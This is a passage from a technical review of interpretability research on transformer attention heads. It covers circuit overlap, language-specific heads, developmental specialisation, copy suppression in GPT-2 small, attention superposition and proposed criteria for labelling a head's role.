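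They also added the "band-specific" connections to the core of connections common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 on the others. However, in every model the gain on the original band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, while they say elsewhere that connections unique to one band do almost nothing to close that gap. The test may have added everything outside the core, in which case it mostly repeats the table's comparison of full circuits.

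Some circuits also transferred worse than the averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words kept more connections. That explanation is plausible. The pattern reversed in four of the five models on a second task, subject-verb agreement. Still, a circuit found on common words can leave out connections that matter for rare ones, even if the mechanism is the same.

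To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a clean separation, though a pretrained model might have a subtler one.

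These results concern connections. A head mask is coarser because it keeps or removes all of a head's outgoing connections at once. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers restored every outgoing connection of its components. Two circuits can therefore look different while using many of the same heads. All 25 heads in this model with the typical induction pattern belonged to the core. The connections that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to a sink or spread their attention widely. For this copying task, the essential heads seem more stable than the connections between them.

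### Different languages

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, kept a model's weights fixed and changed the language of the text. They studied Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using Wikipedia articles in seven to ten languages per model. Their importance score adapts the gradient score of Michel and colleagues:

$$\text{score}_h=\mathbb E_x\left[\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|\cdot\mathbf 1\!\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial\xi_h}<0\right)\right]$$

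The last factor is 1 if the slope is negative, meaning that the head lowers the loss, and 0 otherwise. A head that raises the loss on every input therefore scores 0. A head with slopes of 0.5 on one input and −0.5 on another scores 0.25, because only the second input, where the head lowers the loss, adds to the score.

Liu and colleagues excluded heads that were important in every language, then took the highest-scoring 2% for each language. The table shows some of the changes in perplexity when they masked these heads or the same number of randomly chosen heads.

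| Model and language | Intact | Random heads masked | Language's own heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Vietnamese | 5.14 | 5.20 | 8.91 |
| Mistral-7B, Greek | 2.73 | 2.76 | 3.41 |

The random heads are a weak control because the researchers matched them to the important heads only in number, and the important heads were mostly in lower layers. Comparing languages is a better test. Performance in almost every language fell most when they masked the heads chosen for that language, which general damage from masking lower layers wouldn't explain. But they chose and tested the heads on the same kind of text, so this result alone can't show that the heads matter beyond encyclopedia articles.

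The "language-general" heads they had set aside made up about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama. Masking them lowered the average score for summaries of news articles from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while masking random heads changed it by less than a point. Even these heads mattered more for some languages than others. In Aya, the score fell by 20.4 points for Indonesian but only 1.7 for Hindi.

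The researchers also tested the heads on summarisation. Mistral often summarised foreign-language articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in the right language. After the researchers masked 1% or 5% of its heads, chosen for their importance to English, all its summaries were in the right language. This suggests that heads chosen on Wikipedia also affect the choice of language in other tasks, although the published comparison doesn't include masking random heads.

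Liu and colleagues also trained gates for 14 to 20 high-scoring heads per model, leaving all other weights unchanged. These gates could strengthen a head as well as weaken it. For each language, they trained the gates on 200 reading-comprehension questions and tested them on 800 others. The table gives each model's average accuracy over five languages.

| Model | Intact (%) | Gates on random heads (%) | Gates on selected heads (%) |
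|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.28 | 56.15 | 61.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.98 | 33.68 | 36.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.53 | 25.15 | 29.03 |

The average gain of about 5 percentage points is large for so few trained numbers, but it is weak evidence that heads specialise by language. The selection included language-general heads this time, and the gates may have helped the models answer questions in the expected form. Testing the gates trained for Greek on Vietnamese questions would show how much of the gain depends on the language.

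*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) offers much weaker evidence. Naufil masked heads one at a time in 12 of the later layers of Aya-23-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model answered 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Naufil called a head English-specific if masking it raised or lowered only the English results, and defined Hindi-specific heads the same way.

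Naufil did no significance test, and these categories can appear by chance. Suppose masking any head changes the marks for four answers in each language, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The changes in a given language would cancel out 37.5% of the time. Among 384 heads, about 90 would then seem specific to English, 90 specific to Hindi, 150 important for both and 54 important for neither, even though all the heads behave alike. Naufil lists only 12 heads with no effect on either language, which suggests that he counted even very small changes as effects.

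Naufil also left out the lower layers, where Liu and colleagues found most of the important heads. Their comparison across many languages is reasonable evidence that some heads matter more for one language than for others, and Naufil's results add little to that evidence.

### Different stages of training

The heads a model needs can also change while it trains. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tracked heads that help with ambiguous words across checkpoints (copies saved during training) of two Pythia models. In "She liked the marinated lamb", for example, the lamb is food, while in "She liked the friendly lamb" it is an animal. People had rated how closely related the two uses of a word were in 504 such pairs of sentences. For each pair, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the shared word. They then calculated how much of the variation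 in the ratings these distances explained ($R^2$).

In the model with 14 million parameters, $R^2$ was close to its final value of 0.15 by training step 2,000 of 143,000. At around the same time, two of the four heads in the model's third layer began to attend strongly from the noun to the modifier. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 mostly attended to "of". Head 2 therefore seems closer to a previous-token head than to one that attends specifically to helpful modifiers.

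At each checkpoint, Rivière and Trott set these heads' query and key matrices to zero so that the heads could not choose where to read. In a separate test, they replaced the matrices with those from the first training step. They did the same to the layer's other two heads as controls. Zeroing the chosen heads' matrices left a smaller share of the original $R^2$ than zeroing the controls' did, by about 21 percentage points. With the first-step matrices, the gap was 33 points.

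Disabling head 1 did more damage than disabling head 2 early in training, but less later. The researchers call this "passing the baton". A list of essential heads made at step 2,000 could therefore be out of date by the end of the run. But the model is small, its vectors explain little of the human ratings even with no heads disabled, and each chosen head had only two possible controls in its layer.

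The evidence from the 410-million-parameter model is much weaker. Its final $R^2$ was 0.524, and some of its heads attended to the helpful word even when its position or part of speech changed. Yet disabling six of these heads lowered $R^2$, averaged over all layers, by only about 0.001 more than disabling control heads from the same layers. The layer that matched the ratings best showed no reliable difference. Other heads may supply the same information, since this model has 384 heads and the small one has 24. Selecting heads by their attention patterns may also have picked the wrong ones.

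### Why heads specialise one after another

Head numbers are arbitrary within a layer, so researchers comparing separate training runs have to match heads by what they do. Swapping all four matrices of two heads in the same layer doesn't change the sum of the heads' outputs, so the model's output stays the same. Rivière and Trott repeated the developmental analysis on versions of the small model trained from other random seeds and saw different patterns of specialisation.

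Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, show mathematically how such differences can arise. Their toy model has one attention layer, and each input is a sequence of random vectors. One vector also contains a hidden signal, and the model has to output that vector. Each head $h$ learns a single vector $k_h$, which sets its attention weights, and the model averages the heads' outputs:

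$$\hat y=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_j a_{hj}x_j,\qquad a_{hj}=\frac{\exp(x_j\cdot k_h)}{\sum_m\exp(x_m\cdot k_h)}$$

In one version, the signal has a part that is constant across sequences and a part whose sign flips at random. Turning towards the constant part helps on every sequence, so all the heads quickly do so together. Turning towards the flipping part helps when the sign is positive and hurts when it is negative. For a head with no initial preference, these effects cancel, so the average slope is zero.

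The heads start with tiny random preferences, though. If the vectors have $D$ numbers, these preferences are about $1/\sqrt D$ in size, and training amplifies them. If they grow exponentially at a rate $c$, the time they take to reach a size of about 1 follows from

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D}e^{ct}=1,\qquad t=\frac{\ln D}{2c}$$

Sagitova and colleagues prove that this delay grows with the logarithm of $D$ if the constant part and the initial weights are small enough. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 numbers per vector, both heads began to learn the constant part at about time 1 and moved apart at about time 10. When the signal has more parts, the heads specialise in stages, learning the subtler parts later.

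Random starting weights and random variation in the training data determine which way each head turns. The same role could therefore develop in every training run, but in a different head each time. The toy model can also have more heads than it needs. Extra heads that specialise poorly keep adding noise to the average, because the softmax forces their attention weights to sum to 1. The analysis leaves out most of what a language model contains, including later layers, feed-forward blocks and queries that depend on the text. It shows that heads can specialise in stages without any of these, but not that Pythia's heads do so for the same reason.

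## Can one head be given one role?

This report has already described head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small as a negative name mover in the sentences about Mary and John, and as the strongest counterweight in the work on self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) argues that both are special cases of a single job that the head does on all kinds of text. The paper provides the best evidence so far that one head can have one main role.

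### A head that suppresses copying

Given the text "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small's earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head corrects this in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of a token that has already appeared, here "love".
2. The head's query picks up this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

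McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They first looked for it in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, rather than in sentences written for the purpose. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the same earlier token was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

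The researchers then checked the head's weights across the whole vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits fall most. To test which tokens the head attends to, they used the direction that represents predicting a token as the query, and each token's processed embedding as a key. The best match was the predicted token in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the query came from a token's own embedding instead of a prediction of it. This comparison was needed because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply matched similar tokens might also have passed the first test.

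The last test asks how much of the head's effect this account explains. McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head writes except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head wrote from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of that, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token read. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

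$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{\overline D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

Here $\overline D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For example, if mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.100 and the reduced head moved them by 0.023, the account would explain 77% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where ablating the head mattered most. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of the effect, so most of the unexplained effect lies in what the head writes.

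This description is unusually complete, but it takes the head's attention weights as given. It explains which tokens the head suppresses but, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, not how strongly it suppresses them on a particular text. The detailed results also come from one small model. The same test of where heads attend identified two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 medium, and copy suppression was weaker in the Pythia models.

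The account does explain some of the head's behaviour on narrow tasks. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 7 lowers the logit of the token that induction heads predict more than any other head does. In the Mary-and-John task, it suppresses the name that the name movers predict, so ablating the name movers leaves head 7 less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads in this task to head 7 together with head 10 in layer 11, which also suppresses copying. The backup heads instead attend to a name less when the name movers are already copying it, so they attend to it more when the name movers are ablated.

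### Heads with several jobs

Most heads don't seem to be so specialised. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in years like "1776", which the model splits into two tokens. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the head probably does three jobs rather than one that looks different on different inputs.

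To estimate how common such heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, went through all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer on the outputs of all its heads, lined up end to end before the output projection. Each feature therefore has one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the head's share of feature $i$ is

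$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature's slices have length 3 for one head, 1 for another and 0 for the rest, the first head's share is 75%. For each head, the researchers read examples of the ten features in which its share was largest. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

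That estimate is rough. One unrelated feature among the ten disqualifies a head, and the ranking ignores how often each feature is active, so a head that does one thing nearly all the time could still fail. Interpreting the features also takes human judgement, and the researchers could make sense of only about 80% of those they sampled.

They did confirm one case by ablation. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Ablating it raised the loss on both tasks more than ablating any other head in the layer did. In the Mary-and-John task, the same head is a backup name mover, so the label a researcher gave it would depend on which of the three tasks they studied.

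The number of jobs a head has also depends on how broadly a researcher describes them. Copying digits and copying names could count as two jobs or one. Luger and colleagues faced this problem with a head known for selecting the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it helped to classify sentiment and keep track of speakers in a dialogue. In each case, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. They think this is probably one general role, but they have no description precise enough to test on new examples.

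### Jobs spread over several heads

Several heads can also do a job together that no single head can do, such as favouring "mind" only after "keep … in" and "bay" only after "keep … at". In this invented example, two heads handle three phrases. Whenever head 1 attends to "keep", it adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "wraps". Head 2 adds 4 to "bay" and 3 to "wraps".

| Phrase so far | Weight on "keep", head 1 | Weight on "keep", head 2 | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" | Logit of "wraps" |
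|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| keep it at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| keep it under | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The right word gets the highest score every time, but neither head is solely responsible for producing "wraps". Someone who studied head 1 alone would see it favour "mind" after "keep it under" and might conclude that this was a mistake.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports that small one-layer transformers learn solutions of this kind, which it calls attention superposition. The models were trained on random tokens in which certain combinations, like "keep … in mind", appeared more often than chance. When there were more incompatible combinations than heads, the models spread each combination over at least two heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes another cause. What a model should copy from one token can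 depend on other tokens that the head isn't attending to, so several heads may have to combine their outputs to copy the right information.

Toy models can't show how common this is in language models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a network of 100,000 features to reproduce a layer's effect, with each feature moving information using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and those features were harder to interpret.

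A mixture has more adjustable parameters than a single head, so we would expect it to do somewhat better. But the gap is large enough that many functions are probably spread across heads. Jermyn and colleagues call the result moderate evidence for this and ask readers to treat the whole report as preliminary. They also found signs that functions extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two trained separately.

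*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head that makes no sense may have several functions or may perform one part of a function it shares with other heads, and that nobody knows a language model's true functions in advance. The two cases therefore look the same to someone studying the head.

### Bracket languages

Researchers do know what a model has to compute when the language is artificial. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* uses strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the last unclosed opening bracket. A programmer would do this by keeping a list of unclosed brackets and checking the last one, so one might expect to find a head that attends to that bracket.

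The paper proves that a model can do without this pattern. It considers two-layer transformers whose first layer works out each bracket's type and depth. The proof starts with a string and inserts $\beta$ extra matched pairs, such as "()()()", which leave the right answer unchanged. If $v$ is what the second layer's attention collects from the original string, it now collects

$$v+\beta\,(u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}})$$

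where $u_{\text{open}}$ and $u_{\text{close}}$ are the contributions of the two brackets in a pair. Normalisation then rescales the total to a fixed length. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) when the waiting bracket is square and (−1, 0) when it is round, and each extra pair adds (0, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the totals are (1, 100) and (−1, 100). Rescaled to length 1, they are about (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1), so the difference that determines the answer has almost vanished. A model that is right on strings of any length must therefore have

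$$u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}}=0$$

This balance condition requires only that matched brackets cancel out, so it doesn't determine where the attention goes. A head can give an opening bracket twice the weight of its partner if the partner's vector is twice as long. It can even attend equally to everything if the vectors of matched brackets are opposites. The researchers trained models with attention fixed in this way, and the models were over 99% accurate.

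Ordinary training didn't reliably lead to the expected pattern either. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. To compare two models, they ran both on the same string and summed the squared differences between their attention weights in the second layer. The average difference was 2.20 when the models had information about word order and 2.27 when they didn't, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output in advance, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends on how much the rest of the model can vary.

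These models were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and did much worse on strings of 400 to 500. They had not learned a fully correct method, and some of the variety in their attention may come from differences in how they solved the task. But the equal-attention models show that a model can perform a task even when its attention pattern contains no trace of that task.

The paper also proves that pruning one large random transformer can produce two models that do different things but share any one chosen weight matrix. These are constructed cases, and trained models may be less misleading, but the result is a good reason to check an interpretation of a head's weights against its behaviour, as McDougall and colleagues did on ordinary text. The argument is against judging parts in isolation, and the paper notes that it does not contradict work that traces a whole circuit.

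### Tracing attention through features

Features can show what a head's output means in more detail than a label for the head can. In the Mary-and-John circuit, Wang and colleagues knew that the induction heads passed on some signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that suggested the signal recorded whether the name had come before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

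The researchers tested this by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and extra text in two places, but with the name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured relative to zeroing the outputs. Outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The same method separated two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5 responds when a single token repeats, while head 1 mostly responds only when at least two do. When the researchers changed the earlier of two repeated tokens in real text, head 1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's remained at 0.43.

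These features describe what attention layers write. They don't explain why a head attends where it does, and neither do the mixtures that Jermyn and colleagues trained, which take their attention patterns from the original model. Luger and colleagues address this by breaking up the attention score itself. If the residual stream at position $i$ is roughly a sum of features, with strength $f_a(i)$ and direction $d_a$ for feature $a$, then the score before scaling is roughly a sum over pairs:

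$$q_i\cdot k_j\approx\sum_{a,b}f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,(d_aW_Q)\cdot(d_bW_K)$$

Each term shows how much a pair of features contributes to the score, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. In a poem, for example, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Calling it an "induction head" would leave out that it was matching sounds.

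The method can also explain attention that makes no sense from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave an unrelated "a" an attention weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The largest term paired a feature for Ivory Coast with one for Zambia, which an earlier head had written at the position of "a". Luger and colleagues had already found that this head tends to link places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's own, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. In the Zambia text, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight on "a" to 0.08. But with 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original 0.87.

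This detail takes a lot of work to obtain. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million, and each breakdown covers one pair of tokens, so finding a general rule still requires testing many examples. For the head that links the two halves of a year, the breakdowns suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers had to test the years in turn to discover that it stops attending strongly after 1986.

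### Comparing heads by their weights

Another approach keeps heads as the units but describes how they connect. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, need no input text for this. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix can write in only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its query, key and value matrices each read from 64. The overlap between one head's output space and a later head's query space, for example, is

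$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{m=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_m$$

where the $\theta_m$ are the angles between the two spaces, starting with their closest directions. The result is 0 if the spaces are at right angles and 64 if they are identical. Random spaces would average 64²/768, or about 5.3. An older score by Elhage and colleagues gives extra weight to the directions in which the matrices are strongest, whereas this one counts all directions equally.

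Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether the pairs of heads with the highest overlap included the 36 heads they had labelled with roles from the Mary-and-John circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give roughly 0.25, the new score averaged 0.395 and the older one 0.265. The new score recovered some known connections, such as one from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. It also showed that the output of head 7 in layer 4 overlaps with what many later heads read. This head mostly attends to its own position, and nobody had singled it out in the circuit.

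Such a map shows which heads could pass information to each other, but not what they pass or when. It missed the known connections from induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads, and it ignores the feed-forward blocks. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and some of their scores are hard to use when heads share keys and values, as they do in most current models.

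They also note that head 7 in layer 10, the copy suppressor, scores highly as an induction head. That makes sense if the score measures only attention. Like induction heads, this head attends to the token they predict, but it then lowers that token's logit.

### What a role label needs

A label for a head should therefore come with four things:

1. An input range, which states the kinds of text the label covers and how researchers sampled them. "Negative name mover" is accurate for sentences like those about Mary and John, but says nothing about web pages.
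2. A reading rule, which predicts where the head will attend on new text in that range, including when it should attend to nothing relevant.
3. A writing rule, which predicts what the head's output will do to the logits or to later components.
4. A confirmed effect. Ablating the head should harm the predictions that the label covers, and keeping only the labelled behaviour should preserve most of the head's effect across the range.

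Copy suppression comes closest to meeting all four, although its reading rule doesn't predict how strongly the head attends. The head that links mismatched places has a reading rule that works well on lists of cities but less well on ordinary text. It has no tested writing rule, so labeling it would be premature. A head with several jobs can have several labels, each with its own range. If several heads share a job, both the label and the ablation have to cover the whole group.
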